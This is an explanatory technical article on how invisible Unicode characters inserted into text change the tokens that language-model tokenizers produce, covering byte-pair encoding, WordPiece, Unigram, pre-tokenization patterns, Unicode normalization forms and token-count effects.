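# How Inserted Unicode Characters Change Tokenization and Language Model Behavior

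## Unicode characters, invisible characters and tokens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number from a fixed list. The tokenizer works from the stored text, which can contain characters that are invisible on a screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, has several hundred such characters, and most of them have everyday uses. If one is inserted into a familiar word, the word looks the same to a reader, but the model usually receives different token numbers.

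Take the word "window", stored twice, the second time with a zero-width space between the "n" and the "d":

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | window | window |
| Characters | 6 | 7 |
| Code points | U+0077 U+0069 U+006E U+0064 U+006F U+0077 | U+0077 U+0069 U+006E U+200B U+0064 U+006F U+0077 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 77 69 6E 64 6F 77 | 77 69 6E E2 80 8B 64 6F 77 |

A tokenizer with "window" in its list might convert the first copy to a single number, such as 4120, and the second to three numbers, such as 871, 15003 and 662, for "win", the zero-width space and "dow". (These numbers are made up; every tokenizer has its own list.) Whether the longer sequence causes problems for the model depends on the tokenizer, the model and how many such characters the text contains.

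### Code points, bytes and glyphs

Unicode gives every character a number, called its code point. By convention, people write code points in hexadecimal (base sixteen, with the letters A to F as the digits for ten to fifteen) after the prefix "U+", so the Latin small "a" is U+0061. Code points range from 0 to 10FFFF, for a total of 1,114,112, according to *General Structure*, the chapter on basic principles in the standard that the Unicode Consortium maintains.

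A computer stores each code point as bytes, units of eight bits each. The usual encoding on the web is UTF-8, which uses one byte for each character in ASCII, the old set that covers plain English text. It uses two bytes for code points from there up to U+07FF, three for those from U+0800 to U+FFFF, and four for anything higher. The zero-width space, U+200B, therefore takes three. Its number in binary is 0010 0000 0000 1011. UTF-8 spreads these sixteen bits over three bytes, with the marker 1110 at the start of the first byte and 10 at the start of each of the other two. The result is 11100010 10000000 10001011, or E2 80 8B in hexadecimal. Many tokenizers work on these bytes, so an invisible zero-width space takes up as much of their input as three English letters.

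A glyph is a shape that a font supplies for display on the screen. The Unicode Consortium encodes characters and leaves glyphs to font makers, and the two do not match one to one. The letters "f" and "i" are two characters, but many fonts draw them as one joined shape. An Arabic letter is a single character with up to four shapes, depending on which of its neighbours it connects to. A character can also have no shape of its own. The Unicode Standard has a class of these, called format characters, which it describes as invisible but able to affect the characters around them.

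### What invisible characters are for

| Invisible character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | 3 | Marks a possible line break in scripts without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | 3 | Keeps two letters from connecting |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | 3 | Asks for a closer connection between letters, or fuses several emoji into one |
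| Word joiner | U+2060 | 3 | Forbids a line break |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | 2 | Marks where a word may divide at the end of a line |
| Byte order mark | U+FEFF | 3 | Identifies the encoding at the start of a file |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left marks | U+200E, U+200F | 3 | Settle the direction of text that mixes scripts |
| Variation selectors 1 to 256 | U+FE00 to U+FE0F, U+E0100 to U+E01EF | 3 or 4 | Ask for a particular form of the character before them |

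In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner is part of correct spelling. Persian uses the Arabic script, whose letters connect automatically within a word, but some Persian words, mostly compounds, need a break where the letters would otherwise connect. W3C, the web standards organisation, gives the non-joiner as the way to write that break in its draft *Arabic & Persian Layout Requirements* (2025). r12a's *Persian (draft)*, a set of reference notes on the script, gives the example of "wolves", which is written as *gorg* ("wolf") and the plural ending *-hā* with a non-joiner between them, so that the last letter of *gorg* keeps its word-final shape. A space would produce the same shape but split the word in two. For this reason, W3C asks that software preserve such control characters when it stores or displays text.

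Indic scripts use both joiners. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, a sign called the virama cancels a consonant's vowel, and the consonant then normally fuses with the next one. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the Unicode Standard chapter that defines most of the characters in the table, describes two ways to override this. A zero-width joiner after the virama signals that the consonant should appear in a "half-form". A zero-width non-joiner there stops the fusion and usually leaves the virama visible.

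In English text, the zero-width joiner appears mostly in emoji, and UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Fundamentals*, a guide for programmers, uses emoji as its example. The emoji of a woman at a computer consists of three code points: a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop. Variation selectors also appear in emoji. Adding U+FE0F after the number sign indicates that "#" should be displayed as a colourful emoji. Other selectors specify variants of Chinese characters that differ in detail but not in meaning. A selector works only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed. After any other character it has no effect and software should hide it, so a selector after a Latin letter is normally invisible.

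Software usually draws a soft hyphen as a hyphen if the line breaks there, and otherwise draws nothing. A program uses the byte order mark (U+FEFF) at the start of a file to determine how to read the bytes that follow, and should then discard it. But the same code point once served to prevent line breaks inside text, and older documents still contain it for that purpose, so a program that finds it in the middle of a text can't be sure that deleting it is harmless.

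These characters can get into a text without malicious intent, and people often add them without knowing it. Copying is the most common route, because copying text from a screen also copies its invisible code points. HTML has named codes for the soft hyphen and the zero-width space, which web page authors put into long words and addresses so that the text wraps on narrow screens. Anyone who copies such a passage copies these characters too. Converting between file formats can also introduce them. The Unicode Consortium notes that a byte order mark may appear in UTF-8 text converted from an encoding that uses one. A program that joins two files carelessly can leave the second file's mark in the middle of the result. Some controls for right-to-left text come in pairs, and deleting part of a passage can leave one half of a pair behind. Some people also type these characters directly, and Iran's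 national keyboard layout of 2007 has a key for the zero-width joiner.

The Unicode Consortium writes that processes which analyse text content ordinarily ignore format characters, and that a spell-checker or search function should filter out the joiners before comparing words. It warns that filtering them indiscriminately in Indic scripts can erase distinctions that matter to readers. Tokenizers also prepare text for analysis, but most do little of this filtering, and which characters they remove depends on their design.

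### How text becomes tokens

Subword tokenizers give common words their own vocabulary entries and split rare words into pieces that have entries. A vocabulary of whole words would need an entry for every name, inflection and misspelling, and the model could not represent a word outside it. Using single characters or bytes would avoid that problem, but sequences would be several times longer and take more compute to process.

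Developers draw up this list, the vocabulary, before they train the model. They run a procedure that looks for frequently recurring strings in a large sample of text, and they stop when the list reaches a chosen size, which was about 100,000 for GPT-4. Whether a string gets in depends largely on how often it appears. "Window" has an entry because it is a common word, but almost nobody writes it with a zero-width space after the "n", so no vocabulary is likely to have a token for that string. Three methods of building a vocabulary are common.

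- Byte-pair encoding began as a data compression method, which Philip Gage described in 1994. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit, and each such join is a merge. To tokenize new text, it applies the merges it has learned.
- WordPiece, the method behind Google's 2018 model BERT, also builds larger units out of smaller ones, but it prefers pairs that occur together more often than the frequency of their parts would suggest. On new text it takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what remains.
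- Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts from a very large list of candidate strings, gives each a probability, and discards those whose loss least harms its ability to account for the training text. It then splits new text into the sequence of tokens with the highest total probability.

A vocabulary of characters can't cover everything in Unicode, so a tokenizer needs a way to handle characters it has no entry for. Some tokenizers replace them with a special "unknown" token. Byte-level byte-pair encoding, which OpenAI's GPT models use, starts with all 256 byte values in its vocabulary, so it can tokenize any UTF-8 text. If such a tokenizer has no entry for the zero-width space, it can represent the character as three tokens, one for each of its bytes (E2, 80 and 8B).

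*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of how ten tokenizers handle invisible characters. The researchers counted the tokens for the letter "A" before and after inserting an invisible character between it and the following space. About 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token, compared with 21% of the 1,376 emoji they ran through the same tokenizers. They concluded that tokenizers preserve invisible characters consistently, and about as efficiently as emoji, which people use far more. The test provides little evidence about familiar words, though, because a single letter can't be split.

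The number of a token is only an address. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and these vectors, called embeddings, are what the model computes with. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and each vector has *d* numbers, the embeddings form a table *E* with *V* rows and *d* columns, and token number *i* selects row *i*:

x = E[i]

With 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the table holds about 410 million values. They start random, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to improve its predictions. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. Token numbers don't indicate similarity, so tokens 4120 and 4121 may be unrelated.

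The model therefore starts from different rows for the two copies of "window". The row for "window" was trained on a huge number of sentences about windows. The rows for "win" and "dow" reflect the places where those pieces usually occur, and the row for the zero-width space reflects wherever that character appeared in the training text. The table doesn't record that "win" and "dow" together spell "window", so the model can treat the two copies alike only if later stages of its computation make that connection.

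### Insertion, homoglyphs and hidden messages

The subject here is inserting invisible characters into otherwise unchanged text. Discussions of Unicode and language models often conflate this with replacing letters with lookalikes or writing hidden messages.

Inserting a zero-width space into "window" leaves all the original letters in order, so a program can recover the word by deleting the inserted character. A homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code point, replaces a letter instead. If someone swaps the Latin "o" in "window" (U+006F) for the Cyrillic "о" (U+043E), the string still has six visible characters, but one of the original letters is gone. To repair it, a program needs a table of lookalike characters and has to decide whether a Cyrillic letter is out of place or belongs to a Russian word. Both changes alter the tokens, but a defence against one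 may do nothing against the other. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects model behaviour, tests the two separately, using homoglyphs in English text and zero-width characters in Farsi (Persian) and Chinese.

Invisible characters can encode a hidden message. The sender assigns values to the characters and arranges them in a sequence that a program can decode but a person can't see. The visible text only carries the message, so the questions for a language model are whether it can decode the message and whether it acts on it. Plain insertion encodes no message, so the question is how the inserted characters affect the way the model processes the visible words.

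Homoglyphs and invisible characters can both be used to watermark a text, which means marking it so that its owner or origin can be traced. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) considers both kinds of watermark. The scheme in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* places invisible characters at the ends of words so that someone can later check whether a model was trained on the text. For a model that has not learned the scheme, these characters are simply extra tokens between the words, much like those left by a careless copy and paste.

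## How an inserted character splits a word into different tokens

Byte-pair encoding is the most common of the three methods of building a vocabulary in current language models, and *TokSuite* lists it for nine of its fourteen tokenizers. A training procedure produces an ordered list of merges from a large sample of text, and an encoding procedure then applies that list to any text the model receives. An inserted character interferes with encoding because of how training produces the merge list.

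### How training produces the merges

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted Gage's compression method to words. They used it for machine translation. Their training procedure has four steps:

1. Split every word in the training text into single characters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and add this merge to the list.
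4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the chosen number of merges.

The procedure ignores pairs that cross a word boundary. Each merge adds one unit to the vocabulary, so the final size is the size of the starting set plus the number of merges. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, consists of 256 single bytes, 50,000 tokens created by merges and one special token that marks the end of a document.

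Suppose the training text contains only the words "low" (six times), "lower" (five times) and "wider" (twice), and the developer wants four merges:

| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 11 | lo w, lo w e r, w i d e r |
| 2 | lo + w | 11 | low, low e r, w i d e r |
| 3 | e + r | 7 | low, low er, w i d er |
| 4 | low + er | 5 | low, lower, w i d er |

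In the first round, "o" and "w" also occur together eleven times, and the procedure breaks the tie by taking the pair it found first. After four merges, "lower" is a single unit, while "wider" is still in four pieces because it was too rare.

### Encoding a word with an extra character

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in tiktoken, a software library that includes a simplified version of the encoding procedure for teaching. The code is in openSUSE's packaged copy of the library, *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. The code splits the text into single bytes and looks up every adjacent pair in the merge table. It joins the pair with the lowest rank, which is the one learned earliest in training, and then looks up all the pairs again. When no adjacent pair is in the table, it replaces each remaining unit with its token number.

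With the four merges above, "lower" goes from l o w e r to lo w e r, then low e r, then low er, and finally lower. The next table shows what happens if an invisible character, X, is somewhere in the string:

| Position of X | Merges that still apply | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No X | all four | lower | 1 |
| Before "l" | all four | X, lower | 2 |
| After "l" | e + r | l, X, o, w, er | 5 |
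| After "o" | l + o, e + r | lo, X, w, er | 4 |
| After "w" | l + o, lo + w, e + r | low, X, er | 3 |
| After "e" | l + o, lo + w | low, e, X, r | 4 |
| After "r" | all four | lower, X | 2 |

With X after the "w", "low" and "er" both form, but X separates them, so the fourth merge can't join them. With X after the "o", the second merge fails, so "low" never forms and the fourth merge fails too. Blocking one merge also blocks every later merge that needs its result. Splitting a word into more and smaller tokens than usual is called fragmentation. X itself becomes a noise token, which carries none of the text's meaning.

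A merge joins only adjacent units, so the tokenizer could join the pieces on either side of X only by using a merge that includes X, such as low + X. It would have that merge only if low + X had been the most frequent remaining pair at some point in training. If the training text above also contained one copy of "lower" with X after the "w", the pairs low + X and X + er would each occur once, and the four merges would not change. In real training texts, such pairs are also usually too rare to become merges.

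Real merge tables are much larger than this one, so the fragments on either side of X can combine in ways that never occur in the clean word. If the toy table had a fifth merge, w + er, then inserting X after the "o" would produce lo, X, wer. That merge never applies in the clean word because the "w" has already merged with "lo".

Inserting a character can also expose units that tokenizer training created only as intermediate steps. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which was merged into "safeguard" every time it occurred in their training text. An invisible character before the final "d" would leave "safeguar" on its own. Their translation system would not have recognised it, although they note that undoing merges until every piece is known would solve this. In OpenAI's code, every merge result keeps its own token number, so the tokenizer can output such a unit. But the unit may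 appear very rarely, or never, in the model's training data.

### Where pre-tokenization cuts the word

Most tokenizers cut the text into chunks before they apply any merges. This step, called pre-tokenization, usually uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes which characters may stand together. The merges then run separately inside each chunk, both in training and in encoding. *TokSuite* gives the example of "New York", which most tokenizers cannot turn into a single token, however often it occurs, because the pattern cuts at the space.

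An inserted character can therefore split a word in either of two ways. The pattern may cut the word at that point, and no merge can rejoin it. Or the pattern may keep the word in one chunk, and the word becomes several tokens only because the table has no merge that includes the inserted character.

The tiktoken source contains the patterns for three generations of OpenAI tokenizers. Each pattern is a list of alternatives, and two of them matter here. The table leaves out the special treatment of endings such as "'ll", along with some symbols that only affect speed. It also simplifies GPT-4o's rule for words, which in full makes an additional cut where a capital follows a small letter:

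| Tokenizer | Rule for words | Rule for other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ` ?\p{L}+` | ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+` |
| GPT-4 | `[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?\p{L}+` | ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+[\r\n]*` |
| GPT-4o (simplified) | `[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?[\p{L}\p{M}]+` | ` ?[^\s\p{L}\p{N}]+[\r\n/]*` |

In this notation, `\p{L}` matches any letter, `\p{N}` any number, `\p{M}` any combining mark and `\s` any white space character. Square brackets match one character from the list inside them, or one character not in the list if the brackets begin with `^`. After an item, `?` means zero or one, `+` means one or more, and `*` means zero or more.

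How a pattern treats an invisible character depends on the character's general category, a class with a two-letter code that Unicode assigns to every character. The zero-width space, the two joiners, the word joiner, the soft hyphen, the byte order mark and the direction marks all belong to category Cf (format characters). They are not letters, numbers, marks or white space. Variation selectors belong to category Mn (nonspacing marks), which also includes many accents that attach to the letter before them.

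The table below applies the three patterns to "lower" with a format character (X) or a variation selector (V) after the "w". A slash marks a cut.

| Pattern | One X | Two X | One V | Two V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | low / X / er | low / XX / er | low / V / er | low / VV / er |
| GPT-4 | low / Xer | low / XX / er | low / Ver | low / VV / er |
| GPT-4o | low / Xer | low / XX / er | lowVer | lowVVer |

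GPT-2's rule for words matches only a space followed by letters. The match stops at the inserted character, whichever kind it is, and the rule for other symbols puts that character in its own chunk. GPT-2's tokenizer therefore could not have learned a single token for "lowXer", where X is the inserted character, however often that string appeared in the training text.

GPT-4's rule for words allows one character of almost any kind before the letters. In ordinary text this is usually a space, or perhaps an opening bracket. An invisible character also qualifies, so the pattern cuts before X but not after it, and only the merge table separates X from "er". If there are two such characters, the rule for words fails at that position, and the rule for other symbols matches both as a separate chunk.

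GPT-4o's pattern handles format characters in the same way, but it allows marks within a word. This helps with scripts such as Devanagari, where many vowel signs are marks and GPT-2's pattern would split a Hindi word at each of them. Variation selectors are also marks, so GPT-4o's pattern doesn't split at them. "Lower" with a variation selector inside reaches the merge stage in one piece, but it still becomes several tokens if the table has no suitable merge.

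For languages that use invisible characters in normal spelling, the pattern determines which tokens a tokenizer can learn. In the Persian word for "wolves", GPT-2's pattern separates the zero-width non-joiner from the letters on both sides. The later two patterns keep it with the plural ending that follows. That combination is common in Persian, so a tokenizer trained on plenty of Persian text could learn a single token for it.

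These patterns are also in use outside the models they are named after. In openSUSE's copy of the library, GPT-5 has the same encoding as GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 pre-tokenize in the GPT-4 style, according to *TokSuite*, and Cohere's Aya in the GPT-2 style. (The GPT-4 and Qwen 3 versions differ in how they group digits, which makes no difference here.)

### What the inserted character becomes

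So far X has counted as one token, but the actual number depends on how the tokenizer handles rare characters. X is one token if the vocabulary has an entry for it. Otherwise, the tokenizer usually represents it with byte tokens, which tokenizers produce in one of two ways.

Byte-level encoding starts with single bytes and merges them without regard to character boundaries. Curly quotation marks and dashes, which are very common in English text, begin with the same two bytes as the zero-width space, E2 80, so a byte-level table is likely to have a merge for that pair. The zero-width space would then take two tokens, or one if the table also has a merge that adds its third byte. A three-byte character can take one, two or three tokens, depending on the merges in the table.

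A tokenizer with byte fallback starts with characters and merges them. It uses bytes only for a character that is not in its vocabulary, and it then outputs one reserved token for each byte. Merges don't apply to these tokens, so a zero-width space takes either one token or three. Microsoft's Phi-3 uses this type of tokenizer.

*TokSuite* labels both "byte-fallback", along with GPT-2 and GPT-4o, although OpenAI's code shows that GPT-2 and GPT-4o are byte-level. In either design, the tokenizer can convert the tokens back into the original string, including any invisible characters.

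Tokenizers without bytes in their vocabulary lose information about characters they have no entry for. The original system of Sennrich and colleagues replaced any character that never occurred in the training text with an unknown symbol. The multilingual version of BERT also uses an unknown token. All characters without an entry share the same token number, so the model's input shows that something was there but not what it was. TokenMonster, a tokenizer that learns its own boundaries, ignores unknown characters. Some other tokenizers remove or replace certain invisible characters during normalization, before they split the text.

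### How WordPiece and Unigram reach a different split

An inserted character also disrupts WordPiece and Unigram, even though they don't replay a list of merges when they encode text. For example, a vocabulary might contain "lower", "low", "lo", "wer", "er", "w" and X.

Without X, WordPiece matches the whole word "lower". With X after the "w", no entry matches beyond the third letter, so it takes "low", then X, then "er". With X after the "o", it takes "lo", then X, then "wer". The result depends on which strings have entries and where the search resumes, not on the order in which training learned the entries. (Strictly, WordPiece has separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one.) If X has no entry, BERT's version of WordPiece replaces the entire word with the unknown token, so "lower" is lost along with X. In practice, BERT's tokenizer removes most format characters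 before this can happen.

Unigram picks the split with the highest score, which is the product of the probabilities *p(t)* of its tokens:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₘ)

With these invented probabilities, the clean word remains whole:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| er | 0.01 |
| w | 0.002 |
| low | 0.001 |
| lo | 0.0005 |
| wer | 0.0002 |
| lower | 0.0001 |
| X | 0.00001 |

As one token, "lower" scores 0.0001, ten times the product of the scores for "low" and "er" (0.00001). Inserting an X after the "w" breaks up "lower", so the best remaining split is low, X, er. If the X comes after the "o" instead, the two main candidates are lo, X, wer, which scores 10⁻¹², and lo, X, w, er, which scores 10⁻¹³. Unigram picks the first because its score is higher.

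The probability of every candidate split includes the probability of X as a factor, so that factor doesn't affect which split Unigram chooses. If no vocabulary entry combines X with a letter, Unigram in effect finds the best split separately for the letters before X and the letters after it. The three methods can produce different tokens from the same vocabulary, but none of them can produce the token "lower" when X is inside the word.

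### Extra tokens in ten tokenizers

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* reports how many tokens the inserted character itself adds in ten tokenizers. The researchers started with the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories and kept the 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. The table shows how many of the 130 added no token, one token or more than one when placed after the letter "A", with averages calculated from those counts.

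| Tokenizer | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo (each) | 0 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 95 | 3.5 |
| T5 | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 | 3.6 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 105 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (shared) | 0 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 | 2.8 |
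| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 | 3.2 |

Across the whole table, an invisible character added exactly one token in 286 of the 1,300 combinations of character and tokenizer, which is the 22% that the researchers compared with 21% for emoji. But T5 and Flan-T5 account for 248 of the 286. In the other eight tokenizers, this happened in only 38 of 1,040 combinations, or 3.7%.

The unknown token most likely explains the T5 result. T5's tokenizer has no byte tokens, and *TokSuite* notes that it cannot represent curly brackets. If it replaces nearly every invisible character with the same unknown token, each character adds few tokens because the tokenizer has discarded its identity. The same would happen to most emoji. Two such tokenizers out of ten would alone bring the one-token share to about 20% for both groups, so the near match between 22% and 21% is weak evidence that tokenizers generally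 handle invisible characters as efficiently as emoji. The two groups also differ at other counts, with emoji more often adding two or three tokens and invisible characters more often adding four or none.

Six of the characters added no tokens in Flan-T5, so the researchers thought it had merged them with the "A". Removing the characters during normalization would give the same count, and this seems more plausible than a vocabulary with entries for "A" plus an invisible character.

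The other rows reflect the two ways of using bytes. The study groups Mistral 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B with the byte-level tokenizers, but both use byte fallback, so each character takes either one token or as many tokens as it has bytes. A character can't produce more byte tokens than it has bytes, so at least 105 of the 130 characters must be four bytes long. GPT-4's byte-level tokenizer needs no more than three tokens for any of them, so it must merge some of the bytes in the longer sequences. GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice as large, yet it uses four tokens for 64 of the characters, which shows that a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a shorter encoding for rare characters.

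The averages also represent everyday text poorly because they include the four-byte characters, while the zero-width space and the joiners take three bytes and are far more common than most of the 130. *TokSuite* lists zero-width characters as having their own tokens in GPT-2, GPT-4o and several other tokenizers, which is consistent with the figures above if the listing refers to the few common ones. The 130 characters also exclude variation selectors, which belong to neither of the two categories the study drew on.

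### The length of a text with many insertions

Inserting X inside a word adds the tokens for X and also splits the word into more pieces. In the toy example, inserting X after the "w" turned one token into three, adding one token for X and one for the extra piece of the word. If X is inserted after every character, no two of the original characters are adjacent, so all of the normal compression is lost.

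Let *n* be the number of characters in a text and *i* the number of invisible characters inserted after each one. The new string has *n* original characters and *ni* inserted ones. Each needs at least one token, so the number of tokens *T* is

T ≥ n(1 + i)

If every inserted character takes *k* tokens and every original character takes one, the total is n(1 + ik). Both formulas assume that the tokenizer keeps the inserted characters and that no token combines one of them with another character. For example, a vocabulary with a single token for several consecutive zero-width spaces would produce a shorter sequence.

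For comparison, Jain (2026), in *tiktoken 0.14.0*, gives an average of about four bytes per token for ordinary text. A plain English text of 400 characters therefore takes about 100 tokens. With insertions after every character, it takes:

| Insertions after each character | 1 token each | 2 tokens each | 3 tokens each | 4 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 3,600 |
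| 4 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 5,200 | 6,800 |

Even the smallest figure is eight times the normal length. The 400 original characters now take 400 tokens instead of 100, which accounts for about half of the increase, and the invisible characters' own tokens account for the rest.

The ratio varies with the text and can differ from the average in short samples. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!", which has 18 characters and takes six tokens in the encoding for GPT-4o mini. Inserting a character after each of these 18 would raise the count to at least 36 tokens, six times as many.

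Insertions also use up a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, more quickly. A window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 512,000 characters of plain English, but only 64,000 of those characters if a single-token insertion follows each one. If a provider charges by the token, the price of the input rises about eightfold, although the price of the answer doesn't change unless the model copies the insertions into it. Computation can rise faster than the price because language models relate each token to those before it, and eight times as many tokens form about 64 times as many pairs.

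A single zero-width space left over from copying and pasting typically adds two to four tokens to a text of about 100 tokens, so it has almost no effect on cost or context use.

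## Which invisible characters are removed before tokenization

An inserted character can split a word only if it is still in the text when the tokenizer starts dividing it into tokens. Some tokenizers first rewrite the text into a standard form, a step called normalization. This usually doesn't delete invisible characters, though many developers believe it does. Unicode's normalization forms keep the zero-width space and the variation selectors, and the few tokenizers that remove zero-width characters use extra rules of their own to do so. An application can remove invisible characters before the text reaches the tokenizer, but this risks damaging text that needs them.

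### What the normalization forms change

Unicode often has several ways to store the same text. The letter "Å" can be one code point (U+00C5) or an "A" followed by a combining ring (U+0041 U+030A), and the angstrom sign (U+212B) looks the same as both. A program that compares code points treats these as three different strings unless normalization first converts them to the same sequence.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes four forms, and three of them appear in common tokenizers:

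- NFD, where the D stands for decomposition, splits a character into a base letter and its combining marks. All three versions of "Å" become U+0041 U+030A.
- NFC, where the C stands for composition, splits characters in the same way and then joins them again where it can. All three versions become U+00C5.
- NFKC, where the K stands for compatibility, also replaces characters that Unicode classes as variants of others. The joined "ffi" (U+FB03) becomes three separate letters, and the one-character Roman numeral four (U+2163) becomes "I" and "V". NFC changes neither.

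The fourth form, NFKD, makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves out the final joining.

NFC and NFD only convert between spellings that should look and behave identically. NFKC makes further replacements that can change the meaning, such as turning "10²" into "102". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

None of the four Unicode normalization forms deletes a character for being invisible. All four first replace characters with their decompositions from Unicode's data files, repeating this until nothing is left to replace, and then sort any combining marks into a fixed order. NFC and NFD use only canonical decompositions, which preserve the look and behaviour of the text. NFKC and NFKD also use compatibility decompositions, such as the three separate letters for the joined "ffi". NFC and NFKC finish by joining pairs that have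 a single-character equivalent. The zero-width space, the variation selectors and the soft hyphen have no decomposition of either kind, so all four forms leave them unchanged. The Unicode Consortium also notes that NFC never alters text made up entirely of characters up to U+00FF, a range that includes the soft hyphen (U+00AD).

The table compares the three forms with NFKC_Casefold, a separate operation that does delete invisible characters:

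| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Å (U+00C5) | unchanged | A + ring | unchanged | å |
| Angstrom sign (U+212B) | Å | A + ring | Å | å |
| Joined "ffi" (U+FB03) | unchanged | unchanged | f, f, i | f, f, i |
| Roman numeral four (U+2163) | unchanged | unchanged | IV | iv |
| No-break space (U+00A0) | unchanged | unchanged | ordinary space | ordinary space |
| "window" with a zero-width space inside | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | window |
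| "#" with variation selector U+FE0F | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | # |

The no-break space may be one source of the confusion. It is also invisible on the screen, and NFKC replaces it, so a developer who tries NFKC on it could easily expect NFKC to replace the zero-width space too. NFKC can also replace one invisible character with another. It changes the Hangul filler (U+3164), a blank placeholder in Korean text, to U+1160, another blank placeholder.

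An invisible character can also interfere with normalization. NFC normally joins "e" and a combining acute accent into "é", but if a zero-width space separates them, the string keeps all three code points. The Unicode Consortium notes that an insertion at this point can also make software draw a dotted circle under the accent, which would make the insertion visible.

The Unicode Consortium's stability policy requires that a string of assigned characters always normalize to the same result, so later versions of Unicode can't make NFKC start deleting the zero-width space.

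### Default-ignorable characters

Unicode has a property that covers most invisible characters, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, but it concerns display. The Unicode Consortium explains that software without a font for a Devanagari letter should draw a box or similar sign to show that something is there. Software that doesn't support the zero-width joiner should draw nothing, because the joiner has no shape of its own even in software that supports it. "Ignorable" means that software may display nothing for the character, which stays in the stored text.

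The property applies to almost all format characters, all variation selectors and a few others, such as the Hangul fillers. It also applies to some code points reserved for future characters of this kind. It does not apply to control characters, which software should make visible for security reasons if it can't interpret them. A few format characters also lack the property because they always have a visible shape, including signs that Arabic writers place around or under numbers.

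The Unicode Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as variable names in a program. It replaces characters with their NFKC equivalents, removes differences between capital and small letters, deletes every character with the default-ignorable property, and then applies NFC. The deletion is a separate step because NFKC does not delete all of these characters.

NFKC_Casefold discards too much information to be a good way to prepare text for a language model. It turns "US" into "us" and the German "ß" into "ss". A developer who only wants to delete ignorable characters can use the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property directly, but the set of characters with that property can change between Unicode versions, so two cleaning programs that use different versions might delete different characters.

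### Zero-width characters in fourteen tokenizers

*TokSuite* lists the normalization form and the treatment of zero-width characters for each of its fourteen tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Developer | Unicode normalization | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Google | None | Kept as three bytes |
| TokenMonster | Alasdair Forsythe | NFD | Kept as tokens |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | None | Kept as tokens |
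| GPT-2 | OpenAI | None | Kept as tokens |
| Comma | Common Pile project | None | Kept as tokens |
| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | Google | None | Normalized or removed |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | None | Kept as tokens |
| Tekken | Mistral AI | None | Kept as tokens |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | NFC | Kept as tokens |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | None | Kept as tokens |
| BLOOM | BigScience | None | Kept as tokens |
| Aya | Cohere | NFC | Kept as tokens |
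| Gemma 2 | Google | None | Kept as tokens |
| XGLM | Meta | NFKC | Normalized or removed |

Twelve of the fourteen tokenizers keep zero-width characters. ByT5 has no learned vocabulary and uses each byte as a token, so a zero-width space always becomes three tokens. The three tokenizers that apply NFC or NFD normalization also keep zero-width characters, while mBERT removes them without any Unicode normalization.

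BERT's published code explains the mBERT entry. Before WordPiece starts, a cleaning function deletes every character in Unicode's control and format categories, except tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. The zero-width space is a format character, so "window" with one inside becomes plain "window", and the model receives the word's normal tokens.

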